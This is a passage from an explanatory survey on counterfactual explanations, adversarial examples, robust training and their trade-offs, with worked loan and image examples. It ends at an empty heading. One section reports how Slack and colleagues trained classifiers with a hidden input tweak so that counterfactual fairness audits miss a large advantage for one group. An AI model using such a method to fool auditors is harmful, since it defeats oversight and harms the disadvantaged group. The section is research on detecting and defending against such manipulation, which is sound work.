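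Suppose a generator has learned from lending records that every extra €2,000 of savings comes with one more loyalty card. Bank A approves anyone with €10,000 in savings, and Bank B approves anyone with two cards. Both refuse an applicant who has €8,000 and one card. A search through the generator returns the same counterfactual for both banks, an applicant with €10,000 and two cards.

| Form | Bank A | Bank B |
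|---|---|---|
| €10,000, two cards | approve | approve |
| €10,000, one card | approve | refuse |
| €8,000, two cards | refuse | approve |

The generator would never produce the last two forms, but those are the ones that show what each bank's model responds to. A strict realism requirement can therefore rule out the most informative inputs.

A generator can produce convincing counterfactual images without a classifier. In *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, He and Gori (2026) compare images of patients with images of healthy people, separate what the two groups share from what is specific to each, and swap only the specific part. They consider it an advantage that flaws in a classifier can't affect the result, but this also means we can't learn about any particular classifier from their images. When a method does use a classifier, the realism of its images is therefore not evidence that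 the classifier shaped them.

Several existing experiments help separate the generator's contribution from the classifier's, some by keeping the generator and changing the classifier. Zhao and colleagues used the same generator against a random forest and LeNet, so the difference in search distance (1.24 versus 1.61) must come from the classifiers. This shows that the classifier affects how far the search has to go, but it doesn't show which parts of the picture are due to the classifier.

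The opposite approach keeps the classifier and changes the generator. To save time, Jeanneret and colleagues ran their attack with a shortened version of the diffusion process. When they cleaned the results with the same version, without restoring any of the original pixels, 99.97 per cent of the smile counterfactuals flipped the classifier. With the full version, only 93.37 per cent did, so about one flip in fifteen depended on a technical setting of the generator. They also keep the added noise low because, with too much noise, the cleaning alone could change an image's class.

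Researchers can also check the generator directly, as *GRAIL* (2026) does for measurements over time. If a generator's predictions are sound, about 10% of real observations should fall below its predicted 10th percentile, and likewise for every other percentile. For some types of data, the actual proportion was off by as much as 23 to 40 percentage points. The explanations had scored best for faithfulness on those same types, so a good score is weak evidence that the generator is sound.

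The most convincing tests do not depend on the generator. The photograph of high cheekbones went directly to the classifier, so no generator could have caused the error, although one or two photographs can't show how often it happens. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* describes a more systematic procedure, applied to a classifier that tells freight cars from passenger cars. The program ranks directions by how often a change along them flips the real classifier's prediction, and counts a flip only if the new image has demonstrably changed in the intended way. Rail tracks ranked high, although they don't distinguish freight cars from passenger cars. The experimenters then retrained the classifier not to rely on tracks, and its accuracy, averaged over both kinds of car with and without tracks, rose from 96.4 to 97.2 per cent. This modest improvement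 removes about a fifth of the errors, which would be unexpected if the link with tracks were an artefact of the generator.

### What realism excludes

A realism requirement excludes most faint noise, as long as the generator is good enough to remove it. It also excludes inputs that nobody would call attacks, such as the law student's grade average of 8.4 or the form with €10,000 and one card. It keeps every realistic input that the model gets wrong, so a model would have no adversarial examples left only if it made no mistakes on realistic inputs. Such a model would be nearly the perfect classifier that Freiesleben imagined.

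*Generative Example-Based Explanations* never counts a realistic input as an adversarial example. By that rule, the photograph of the person with high cheekbones would be only a counterfactual. But the classifier would still be wrong about it, and someone who wanted to pass as smiling could still use the make-up.

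## Whether the fault lies in the model

When a search for a counterfactual returns faint noise, either the search or the classifier could be at fault. Diffusion-based methods such as ACE in effect treat the search as the problem, since they filter out the noise and leave the classifier unchanged. But the noise flipped the output, so the classifier must respond to it. If the same search returns readable changes on a classifier trained differently, the noise is at least partly due to the original classifier.

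### Patterns that people don't use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that a classifier often responds to apparent noise because it has learned patterns that people can't make out but that do predict what a photograph shows. It might also respond to noise because it has learned something meaningless.

Suppose a model tells dogs from cats by two measurements of a photograph. Snout length averages 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. A faint texture averages 0.1 for dogs and −0.1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If both follow bell curves, either measurement alone identifies the animal 84 per cent of the time. If an attacker can shift either measurement by up to 0.2 in the most harmful direction, a model that uses only the snout is still right 79 per cent of the time, but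 one that uses only the texture is right 16 per cent of the time.

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Let the label y be 1 for a dog and −1 for a cat.

- A feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average.
- It is robustly useful if y·f(x + δ) is still positive on average when an attacker chooses the worst allowed change δ for each input.

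A non-robust feature is one that is useful but not robustly useful. In the example, y·f(x) averages 0.71 for both measurements. Under attack it falls to 0.57 for the snout and −0.71 for the texture, so the texture is non-robust. Ordinary training ignores this difference, and a model trained only for accuracy will use both.

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which only the adversarial pattern fits the label.

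1. They took a photograph, say of a dog, and chose a class for it, say "cat".
2. They searched for a small change that made an ordinary network answer "cat".
3. They labelled the altered photograph "cat", though it still looked like a dog.
4. They did this for the whole training set, trained a new network on the result, and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

In one version they chose the new class at random. In the other, the old class determined the new one, so every dog might be labelled a cat and every cat a bird. They used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad groups of animals.

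| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on normal Restricted ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would be right 10 or 11 per cent of the time. The last row is the most striking, because a network that had learned what dogs look like from that training set would call a normal dog a cat and do worse than guessing. The network must have learned from the faint patterns, even though the visible features pointed to another class.

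A companion experiment removed the non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues altered an unrelated photograph until it produced nearly the same response in a robust network's last hidden layer as a given training photograph, then gave it the training photograph's label. A new network trained on such images in the ordinary way was accurate and fairly robust. When they built the images with an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. Fragility therefore comes partly from the data, not only from the training method.

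These shared patterns would also explain why images that mislead one network often mislead another, as Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the mislabelled photographs. The kinds that learned most from them were also misled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

### Objections to the experiment

Gabriel Goh objected that the altered photographs might contain traces of visible features. For example, a change that makes a network classify a photograph as a cat could add a slight hint of a cat's ear. Goh measured this leakage in the version with random classes and found that it could account for a small part of the accuracy. The objection is weaker for the version with fixed classes, where the visible features strongly indicate the wrong class.

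Goh also noticed that the definition of a non-robust feature includes contrived features. For example, adding a meaningless but very fragile pattern to snout length gives a feature that is useful because of the snout and non-robust because of the pattern. Ilyas and colleagues accept this gap in their definition, but reply that their networks would not have done well on normal photographs if they had learned only such mixtures.

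Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't carry over to other networks, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs". Ilyas and colleagues had already conceded that such bugs exist, so the title of their paper overstates their argument. Non-robust features are only one of the causes of adversarial examples.

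Another reason for doubt is that the normal photographs in the test came from the same collections as the training photographs. The patterns predict the class in those collections, but they could be accidents of how people gathered or compressed the images. If so, they would be of little use elsewhere.

If the patterns are predictive, a counterfactual that looks like noise can be an accurate account of the model. In the dog and cat example, the most accurate model weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance, which is 1 for the snout and 0.1/0.01 = 10 for the texture. It is right 92 per cent of the time. Its nearest counterfactual to an average dog lowers the texture by 0.20 and the snout by only 0.02. A person would see an unchanged dog, but the model does rely mostly on texture. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on non-robust features, we can't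 expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to what the model responds to.

Shortening the snout by 2 would also change this model's output to "cat", and people could see that change. But it is ten times as large as the texture change, so a search for the nearest counterfactual won't return it. The search returns noise because we asked for the smallest change, and the model's learned weights make the smallest change noise.

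### Training against the worst small change

Adversarial training changes those weights. Let L(w; x, y) be the loss, which measures how badly a model with weights w does on an input x with label y. Ordinary training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss. Adversarial training solves

minimise over w: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(w; x + δ, y) ].

The program searches for the inner maximum by attacking the model. It holds the weights fixed and changes the input in several small steps that increase the loss, keeping the input within ε of the original. Then it adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered input, which keeps its original label. It repeats both parts throughout training, so the attack always targets the current version of the model.

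In a linear model, the worst change of straight-line length ε lowers the correct class's lead by ε‖w‖. A large weight increases this reduction, so it is justified only if the feature separates the classes by a wide margin. The table shows this for the dogs and cats, with ε = 0.2.

| Weights on snout and texture | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Nearest counterfactual to an average dog |
|---|---|---|---|
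| 1 and 10 (best without attacks) | 92% | 50% | snout −0.02, texture −0.20 |
| 1 and 0.5 (about the best under attack) | 85% | 80% | snout −0.84, texture −0.42 |

Training for the worst case cuts the relative weight of the texture by a factor of 20. The nearest counterfactual is then almost five times as far away, and most of the change is a shorter snout.

Ilyas and colleagues proved a similar result for classes that follow bell curves. Adversarial training learns the correct average of each feature but overestimates its variance. If the features vary independently, a true variance v becomes

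v/2 + k + √(kv + v²/4),

where k is larger for larger ε. With k = 0.2, the variance of the snout rises from 1 to 1.37, but that of the texture rises from 0.01 to 0.25. Dividing the averages by these variances gives weights of 0.73 and 0.40, in nearly the same proportion as the last row of the table.

They also proved that adversarial training can turn the gradient towards the line that joins the averages of the two classes. In the example, the angle between the gradient and the line from the average dog to the average cat is 79 degrees for the most accurate model and 21 degrees for the model with weights 1 and 0.5. A search that follows the second model's gradient moves a dog roughly in the direction of a cat, so we might expect the result to look like a cat.

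### The same search on a robust model

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, showed this with photographs. They altered images to raise a robust classifier's score for a chosen class, within a limit on the total change. Although this is an ordinary targeted attack, it gave horses stripes when the target was "zebra", turned apples into oranges, and made rough sketches of animals look something like photographs. Starting from blurry random images, the same procedure produced recognisable pictures of many ImageNet classes, even though the classifier was only 45 per cent accurate.

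These images were still partly adversarial. They scored higher than BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time, on a standard measure that relies on another network's confidence (259 to 233). But they did much worse on a measure that compares generated images with real ones (36.0 to 7.4, where lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues explain that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which tend to also work on other networks and so inflate the first score.

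A robust classifier can also learn the wrong visible feature. Santurkar and colleagues trained one to tell horses from zebras, but it relied on the background, so the counterfactual search changed the background instead of the animal. The resulting counterfactual is readable and useful, since anybody can see what is wrong with the classifier. Boreiko and colleagues likewise used counterfactuals from robust models to find ImageNet classifiers that depended on spurious features.

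In *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, Augustin, Meinke and Hein defined a visual counterfactual as the image within a fixed distance of the original for which the classifier's confidence in the target class is highest. When they searched for such images using an ordinary network, the search only added noise to the original, so they concluded that searching directly over pixels requires a robust network.

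RATIO is a training method designed to fix a problem with adversarial training, which on its own left networks too confident about images that belonged to none of the classes. It adds a second worst-case term to the training objective. It slightly alters unrelated images to make the network as confident as possible, then trains the network to give every class equal probability on those images. The network then tends to become confident only once recognisable features of a class have appeared, which makes its counterfactuals clearer.

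*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) reports the same contrast for a search that goes through an image generator. On photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals, the search mostly returned adversarial examples for an ordinary classifier. For a robust classifier, its results made more sense, but they still changed more of the picture than they should have and contained local flaws. The paper's own method, PCG, measures distance using robust networks and produces readable changes even for an ordinary classifier. Readable changes, such as the shortened snout in the example, therefore exist for ordinary classifiers too, and a search that uses a suitable distance can find them instead of noise.

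These comparisons change only the classifier and keep the search fixed, so they are good evidence that the noise comes from what the classifier has learned. But they don't provide a way to explain a classifier already in use, because a robust model's counterfactuals describe only that model. An ordinary model trained on the same photographs may still rely on texture.

### Changes that people see

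If robust networks rely on the features that people use, small changes to an image that flip a robust network's classification should also affect people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested this in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They altered animal photographs using either an ordinary network or a robust one, and showed them to 119 people online. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, and the person then chose one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab.

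The largest alterations in the main comparison had a straight-line length of 30. Two typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart, and random noise of length 30 doesn't stop people from recognising an object.

| How the researchers chose the change | Effect on people at length 30 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | hardly any |
| Robust network, away from the true category | about 90% of answers no longer named the original category |
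| Robust network, towards a chosen category | about 60% of answers named the chosen category (chance is 11%) |
| Blending in a photograph from the chosen category | no more than chance |

The effect was much the same for viewing times between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds. It also occurred with pictures from the internet and social media, where 55 per cent of answers named the chosen category. But people typically needed a change about twice as large as the robust networks did for the same effect.

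A "small" change here can still be visible. A change of length 30, spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in these photographs, would shift each number by about 20 steps out of 255, roughly ten times as much as the change that made a network label the panda a gibbon. People also had to choose one of the nine categories, so some of those who answered "cat" may have seen a strange dog with something cat-like about it. Gaziv and colleagues used only one family of networks, so they can't say whether such a change exists near every photograph.

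If most people see a cat in an altered picture of a dog, the true label has arguably changed, and a network that answers "cat" is no longer wrong. By Freiesleben's definition, such an image isn't an adversarial example. The ordinary network's images were adversarial examples because they still looked like dogs to people, though they were altered within the same limit by the same kind of search. Whether a search returns errors or sensible alternatives can therefore depend on the model alone.

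### Counterfactuals as training data

*Counterfactual Training*, by Patrick Altmeyer and three colleagues at Delft, builds this connection into model training. The aim is a model whose nearest counterfactuals are already plausible and actionable, so that nobody has to filter them afterwards.

1. The program picks some training cases, say refused loan applications, and a target class for each. It also draws a real case from the target class.
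2. It searches for a counterfactual to each case in small steps, following the gradient of the model as it currently stands.
3. On the way, it saves an unfinished counterfactual, the last point within the limit ε on each feature's change, as an adversarial example with the original case's label.
4. If the search reaches the target class, the program also saves the finished counterfactual.
5. It then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the sum of four penalties.

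The first penalty is for errors on ordinary training cases, and the second is for errors on the unfinished counterfactuals. The third is the model's score for the target class on the finished counterfactual minus its score on the real case. Reducing it trains the model to score real approved applications higher than the artificial ones found by its own search. As the counterfactuals become more like real cases, the two scores converge and the penalty has less effect. The fourth keeps the scores from growing without limit.

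For features that can't change on request, such as age, the program copies the counterfactual's value into the real case before comparing the two, so that it doesn't penalise the model for a difference in age. Altmeyer and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this makes a linear model rely less on a feature protected in this way, relative to other features. A refused applicant should then be able to get a better decision by changing the features they can change.

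The method was compared with ordinary training of the same small networks. In the table, plausibility is the average distance from a counterfactual to real cases of the target class, and cost is the size of the change when some features are protected. The protected feature was an age variable in the personal and housing datasets, and the top and bottom rows of pixels in the digit images.

| Data | Distance to real cases | Cost | Searches that succeeded: ordinary / counterfactual training |
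|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | no clear change | no clear change | 99% / 70% |
| California housing | 11% lower | 44% lower | 100% / 100% |
| Default Credit | 10% lower | 18% higher | 100% / 74% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 11% lower | 66% lower | 100% / 97% |
| Handwritten digits | 6% lower | 35% higher | 100% / 100% |

The models also became much more robust and mostly kept their accuracy on unaltered data, though accuracy fell substantially on Give Me Some Credit. Plausibility on real data improved modestly by this measure. A second measure, which compares whole sets of counterfactuals with sets of real cases, improved by 25 to 63 per cent on the four tables but gave no clear result for the digits. Altmeyer and colleagues report their largest gain, over 90 per cent, on an artificial dataset of two concentric circles.

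Altmeyer and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals for the digits needed larger changes after the new training because it removed the small adversarial changes that had worked on the ordinary network. If so, part of the increase is an improvement, because the explanations rely less on adversarial changes. The failed searches are harder to excuse, since more than a quarter of those on Adult and Default Credit found no counterfactual, and the reported sizes of change leave those cases out. Altmeyer and colleagues say that longer searches would succeed more often.

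The protection of age was also uneven. One measure of the model's reliance on age fell from 0.20 to zero on Default Credit but rose from 0.16 to 0.71 on Give Me Some Credit. A model can also infer a protected feature from correlated ones, such as age from years in work. A lender who controls which features count as changeable could steer the model towards features that some groups find much harder to change.

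### What robustness costs

Most robust models lose some accuracy on normal images. The table shows results from Augustin and colleagues, with accuracy on normal images first and accuracy under attack second. The attacks could move an image a straight-line distance of up to 0.5 for the two CIFAR datasets and 3.5 for the larger photographs of Restricted ImageNet.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Restricted ImageNet |
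|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% / 0.0% | 81.5% / 0.0% | 96.6% / 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 90.8% / 70.4% | 70.6% / 43.2% | 93.5% / 47.7% |
| RATIO, with half the training radius | 93.5% / 70.5% | 74.4% / 42.4% | 95.5% / 43.0% |

The loss of accuracy is largest on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, so telling them apart depends more on non-robust features. RATIO recovers part of the loss, partly because it uses a smaller radius. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with half the radius reached 94.0 per cent accuracy on normal images and 65.0 per cent under attack.

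Ordinary training still produces fragile models. In the 2026 tests in *Counterfactual Training*, the accuracy of some conventionally trained networks fell almost to zero under attack. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* reports that searches for counterfactuals on non-robust classifiers mostly produced adversarial examples. Both studies used fairly small networks, so we can't tell from them how robust the largest current models are.

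Robustness has a more direct drawback for people who want a better decision. A perfectly robust model wouldn't flip for any change smaller than ε, so a correctly refused applicant would have to change by at least ε to be approved. Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023), in *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations*, measured the effect on German Credit, Adult and COMPAS, with training radii from 0 to 0.3. Recourse required larger changes on robust models than on ordinary ones, and the gap widened as the radius grew. The share of searches that found a successful change also fell, on average reaching zero for radii above 0.2.

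Krishna and colleagues limited the resources available to each search, so that zero means only that no search found a change that worked within its limit. With a linear score function, a large enough change always flips the output unless every weight is zero. But strong adversarial training can push weights close to zero, and the model then gives nearly everyone the same answer.

Their theorems add less than their experiments. The theorems on cost put an upper limit on how much the size of the change a counterfactual requires can differ between the two kinds of model. They don't show that it does differ, or which kind requires the larger change. The theorem for linear models also starts from a formula for the counterfactual with an extra factor of λ. For the bank that scores applicants by 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10, with λ = 0.1, that formula gives an increase of about €360 in income and €480 in savings,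 but our applicant actually needs about ten times as much.

Hardy, Yetukuri and Liu (2023) reply in *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs* that the problem is using one radius for everyone. Some applicants are naturally close to approval, and a fixed radius pushes the boundary away from them too. Adaptive training gives each training case its own radius, which grows when an attack on that case fails and shrinks when one succeeds. A related method widens the gap between the boundary and the cases the model already gets right.

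Both methods were tested on Adult and two credit datasets. Recourse required smaller changes than under ordinary adversarial training, and with the gap-widening method the changes were almost as small as on a model with no protection. The counterfactuals were also closer to real approved applicants. But these models were less robust to attacks within the radius that the fixed method had trained for, though more robust to larger attacks.

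Hardy and colleagues add that easy recourse isn't worth preserving if it only games the model, because following such advice puts both the lender and the borrower at financial risk.

Adversarial training doesn't distinguish gaming from improvement, though. Suppose a borrower needs at least €10,000 in savings to be able to repay, and the training radius covers €1,000 of savings or one loyalty card. Someone with €8,000 who takes out a second card still can't repay, so the program correctly trains the model to keep refusing them. Someone with €9,500 who saves €1,000 more can repay, but the program keeps the original label and trains the model to refuse them too. Adaptive training has the opposite weakness. When a second card flips the decision, the program treats this as a successful attack and shrinks that applicant's radius, so the card may remain an easy way to get the loan.

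## What a flipped decision says about the model

Retraining can produce a model with better counterfactuals, but most people who want an explanation have to deal with a model already in use. Freiesleben's loan applicant, for example, might learn that the bank would have accepted her with two more pets. She could draw three conclusions from this:

1. The model would approve her form if it listed two more pets.
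2. The model generally relies on the number of pets.
3. The number of pets is a good reason to approve a loan.

A flipped decision establishes only that the model decides differently when given the changed form. Anyone who can run the model can check this by entering that form, and it is true whether we call the form a counterfactual or an adversarial example.

### From one flip to a general pattern

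Suppose the bank that scores applicants by income and savings also counts pets, so that its score is 3x₁ + 4x₂ + 0.01p − 10, where p is the number of pets. An applicant with €10,000 of income, €17,475 of savings and no pets scores −0.01. Two pets would have raised the score to 0.01 and got this applicant the loan. But two pets add only as much to the score as €50 of savings, and an applicant with €10,000 of income and €10,000 of savings, who scores −3, would need more than 300 pets.

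A flip can also come from an irregularity that fits no general pattern. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, measured this with pictures of two invented animals, told apart by how close one pair of legs sits to the middle of the body. Colour gave an extra clue when the legs left doubt. The shape of the blocks that make up the animals differed between the two only when the legs already settled which it was, and background and posture were random. The researchers trained a network that was right 96.7 per cent of the time, then changed only one property of each picture.

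| Property changed | Answers flipped | Change in score explained by a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the legs | 41.7% | 93% |
| Colour of the animal | 7.1% | 75% |
| Shape of the blocks | 3.9% | 31% |
| Bending of the body | 3.6% | 0% |
| Colour of the background | 2.6% | 1% |

Bending the animal flipped almost as many answers as changing the shape of its blocks, but only changing the shape tended to move the score in a consistent direction. A single flip would look the same in both cases, so we have to repeat each change on many pictures to tell the two kinds of change apart.

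Consistency isn't a perfect test either. If a model accepts a form when exactly one of two boxes is ticked, it relies on both boxes, and changing either one always flips the decision. But ticking the first box raises the score when the second is empty and lowers it when the second is ticked, so a straight line could explain none of the pattern. It therefore helps to count the flips as well as record their direction, and to change features together as well as one at a time.

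For text, *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automatically tests many examples to see whether a classifier relies on surface patterns, such as the presence of a particular word. It uses MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs in which a model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears, but a model trained on these pairs may not have learned this pattern. A language model proposes patterns of this kind, and the program keeps those associated with a particular label in two separate parts of the data. A language model then rewrites sentences to remove the pattern without changing the right answer, and another checks the result. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls significantly on average, Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that it relies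 on the pattern.

By this test, the language model BERT relied on nine of ten patterns, but the related model RoBERTa relied on only six. The test confirmed no patterns for sentiment classifiers. A correlation in the training data is therefore weak evidence that a model uses it. The results for individual patterns are less certain, because when a sentence contained several patterns, the program usually removed them together.

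A model may rely on a feature that is a bad reason for its decision. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) calls a counterfactual "true" if it flips the decision by changing a causal feature, and "false" if it does so by changing a confounding one. The names can mislead, because both kinds correctly describe a change that flips the model's decision. To tell them apart, we need knowledge of the subject, such as loans or tumours, that we can't get from the model.

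### Whether to show people the odd ones

A developer has good reason to want counterfactuals that look adversarial. The two extra pets show that the score depends on something irrelevant, and a change that looks like noise may expose a non-robust feature that an image classifier uses heavily. If a program discards every odd result, the developer sees only changes that fit what people already expect.

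The same results can mislead the applicant. She may think that the bank gives pets a lot of weight, or she may get two pets to improve her chances. The bank told her nothing false, but she has taken a fact about one form as a general reason or as advice. The bank could prevent the first mistake by saying how rarely pets decide an application, but most counterfactual explanations describe a single case and don't include that figure.

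Many researchers prefer to prevent both mistakes by showing only plausible counterfactuals. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, point out a drawback. They used three methods to alter a handwritten 9 until an ordinary network classified it as a 7. The method of Wachter and colleagues returned an image almost identical to the original, and another method returned something that looked like an adversarial example. The third, REVISE, which searches through an image generator, produced a much more convincing 7. The network classified all three as 7s with high confidence, so the flipped answer alone can't show which image best represents what the network has learned.

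### Faithful or plausible

Altmeyer and colleagues therefore define two standards for a counterfactual x′ in the target class y′:

- x′ is plausible if it could have come from p(x | y′), the distribution of real cases in that class;
- x′ is faithful if it could have come from p_M(x | y′), the distribution that the model M has learned for that class.

A classifier doesn't contain a distribution of inputs, but one can be derived from its scores. The energy of an input is minus the model's score for the target class. Starting from random values, a program repeatedly moves the input towards lower energy and adds a little noise. After many steps, the result is a sample of what the model classifies as, say, a 7. A counterfactual's unfaithfulness is its average distance to many such samples, and its implausibility is its average distance to real 7s.

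Their method, ECCCo, searches for the input x′ that minimises

classification loss + λ₁ · d(x′, x) + λ₂ · energy + λ₃ · uncertainty.

The first two terms are the usual ones for counterfactuals, and the third favours inputs that are typical for the model. For the last term, the program uses held-back cases to work out which labels remain credible for x′ at a chosen error rate. The penalty grows with the number of credible labels.

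For the bank that scores applicants by 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10, the energy of an approval is 10 − 3x₁ − 4x₂, which keeps falling as the applicant gets richer. Only the distance penalty stops the search from recommending ever greater wealth. Altmeyer and colleagues report that ECCCo sometimes overshoots.

The comparison covered eight datasets. The table gives results on California Housing for two models, and lower numbers are better. One model combines several ordinary networks, and the other combines networks trained both to classify inputs and to generate realistic ones. ECCCo+ searches over a few combinations of features that account for most of the variation in the data.

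| Method | Ordinary model: unfaithfulness | Ordinary model: implausibility | Generative model: unfaithfulness | Generative model: implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 0.60 |

Faithfulness and plausibility conflict on the ordinary model, where ECCCo's counterfactuals are the most faithful and the least plausible. The two standards nearly coincide on the generative model, and ECCCo+ does well on both.

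The row for REVISE shows how a realism filter can hide a defect. Its counterfactuals are about equally plausible for the two models (0.58 and 0.59) because its generator supplies the realism that the ordinary model lacks. Someone who saw only those counterfactuals couldn't tell that one model had learned a much less realistic picture of the data. With ECCCo, the difference is obvious (1.94 and 0.69). This is why *Counterfactual Training*, by some of the same researchers, argues that plausibility should come from the model rather than from the method that generates the explanations.

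ECCCo is only modestly more faithful, though. On the ordinary model, its unfaithfulness is 9 per cent lower than the oldest method's, and for an ordinary network on handwritten digits, all five methods tested score between 0.243 and 0.248. The comparison also favours ECCCo, because its search lowers the same energy used to generate the samples it is judged against.

Altmeyer and colleagues' definition of faithfulness is also narrower than the word suggests, because it measures how typical a counterfactual is of the inputs that the model puts in the target class. The method of Wachter and colleagues scores worst on faithfulness for both models, yet every counterfactual it finds correctly describes what the model would do. Measuring typicality is useful for finding out what the model has learned, but typical inputs tend to be further from the original. ECCCo therefore generally requires larger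 changes, which makes it less suitable for advising an applicant.

### Models built to pass an audit

Auditors sometimes use counterfactuals to check whether a model treats two groups equally, by comparing how much people in each group would have to change to get a better decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained models that pass this check even though one group can get a better decision far more easily.

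They exploited the way many programs search. These programs start at the original form and improve it step by step until no small step helps, so they can stop at a counterfactual that is far from the nearest one. Slack and colleagues trained each model together with a small alteration δ, which a dishonest company could add to the forms of the group it favours. The training had five aims:

- the model should classify cases accurately;
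- searches from the original forms should find changes of similar size for both groups;
- searches from the favoured group's forms plus δ should find much smaller changes;
- the model should already give the altered forms a high score;
- δ should be small.

In one of Slack and colleagues' examples, a man and a woman who were refused a loan receive similar explanations. Each would have to be more than two years older and borrow $210 to $310 less. But if the man's age on the form is 32.5 instead of 32, the same search produces an explanation in which he would have to borrow just $15 less and take one month longer to repay.

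The experiment tested four search methods on two datasets. One dataset, Communities and Crime, describes places in the United States by 99 features, and the model predicts whether each place has violent crime. The disadvantaged group was majority-black communities. The table shows the average size of the change needed for a low-risk prediction.

| | Wachter and colleagues | Sparse version | Prototypes | DiCE |
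|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly black communities | 35.7 | 54.2 | 22.4 | 49.6 |
| Other communities | 35.3 | 52.1 | 22.7 | 42.6 |
| Other communities, after adding δ | 1.8 | 22.6 | 8.5 | 9.6 |
| Model's accuracy (81.2% if unmodified) | 80.9% | 77.9% | 79.2% | 81.1% |

With the first method, the hidden advantage was a factor of 20, and the model's accuracy hardly changed. On the German Credit data, where the search could change only seven features, the factor was between 1.8 and 2.2.

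The auditor's counterfactuals do flip the model's decision, but the auditor wrongly assumes they are the nearest ones. Because δ is small, the nearby counterfactual found from the altered form is also fairly close to the original form, and the auditor's search missed it. A check for realism wouldn't have helped, since the manipulated models' counterfactuals were about as close to real cases as those of an unmodified model.

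The best defence was to start the search from a randomly altered copy of the form. This cut the advantage from a factor of 20 to 1.2, though the model trained for this search was only 75.3 per cent accurate. Using fewer features or a smaller network also helped. For the manipulation to work, the company has to know which search the auditor will use. Slack and colleagues tried it only on neural networks. It shouldn't work against a verifier that proves a counterfactual is the nearest, but verifiers can handle only fairly small networks.

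### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can plant a shortcut in the training data to check whether a method reveals what a model relies on. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, ordinary testing often misses shortcuts because the test images contain them too. For example, one pneumonia detector relied on marks that differed between hospitals.

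Bender and colleagues planted shortcuts in three datasets. In the first, they added a copyright tag to portraits so that it correlated with smiling. In the second, they made the brightness of the background correlate with the brightness of a square that the network was supposed to judge. In the third, all the images of malignant tissue came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another. They then used four methods to generate counterfactuals for the networks trained on these datasets. A simulated user who knew the right answers labelled the counterfactuals, and each network was retrained on them. The table gives the share of attempts that flipped the network's decision, followed by the share of its errors that disappeared after retraining.

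| Method | Copyright tag | Background | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34% / 38% | 3% / 0% | 57% / 7% |
| DiME | 89% / 3% | 32% / 9% | 93% / −4% |
| FastDiME | 58% / 8% | 24% / −3% | 78% / 16% |
| SCE (their own) | 94% / 70% | 100% / 93% | 53% / 22% |

DiME flipped the network's decision on 93 per cent of the tissue images, but training the network on the resulting images made it slightly worse. On the portraits with copyright tags, only 12 per cent of DiME's flips also worked on a second network trained to imitate the first, so most of those flips probably depended on peculiarities of the first network's weights.

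Besides using a smoother imitation of the classifier, SCE prevents each new counterfactual from repeating the last one, to look for several directions of change. For a classifier of blond hair, it found that darkening the hair flipped the decision, and so did making the face look more masculine. Someone who saw only the darker hair would have thought the classifier worked as intended.

These tests also provide some support for realism filters. When Bender and colleagues removed the filter from SCE, the share of errors that SCE repaired on the background task fell from 93 to 33 per cent. A bright background is a realistic feature, so the filter lets it through while removing noise that would obscure it. A filter can therefore help expose a visible shortcut, even though it hides a model's reliance on faint patterns.

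*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compares this kind of repair with four others on small sets of images with strong shortcuts. Repair with counterfactuals was the most consistently effective. Sidney Bender, one of the study's two authors, helped develop that method, so an independent comparison would be valuable. The simulated user in Bender and colleagues' experiments also never misreads an image, whereas real people do.

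### Whether counterfactuals help people

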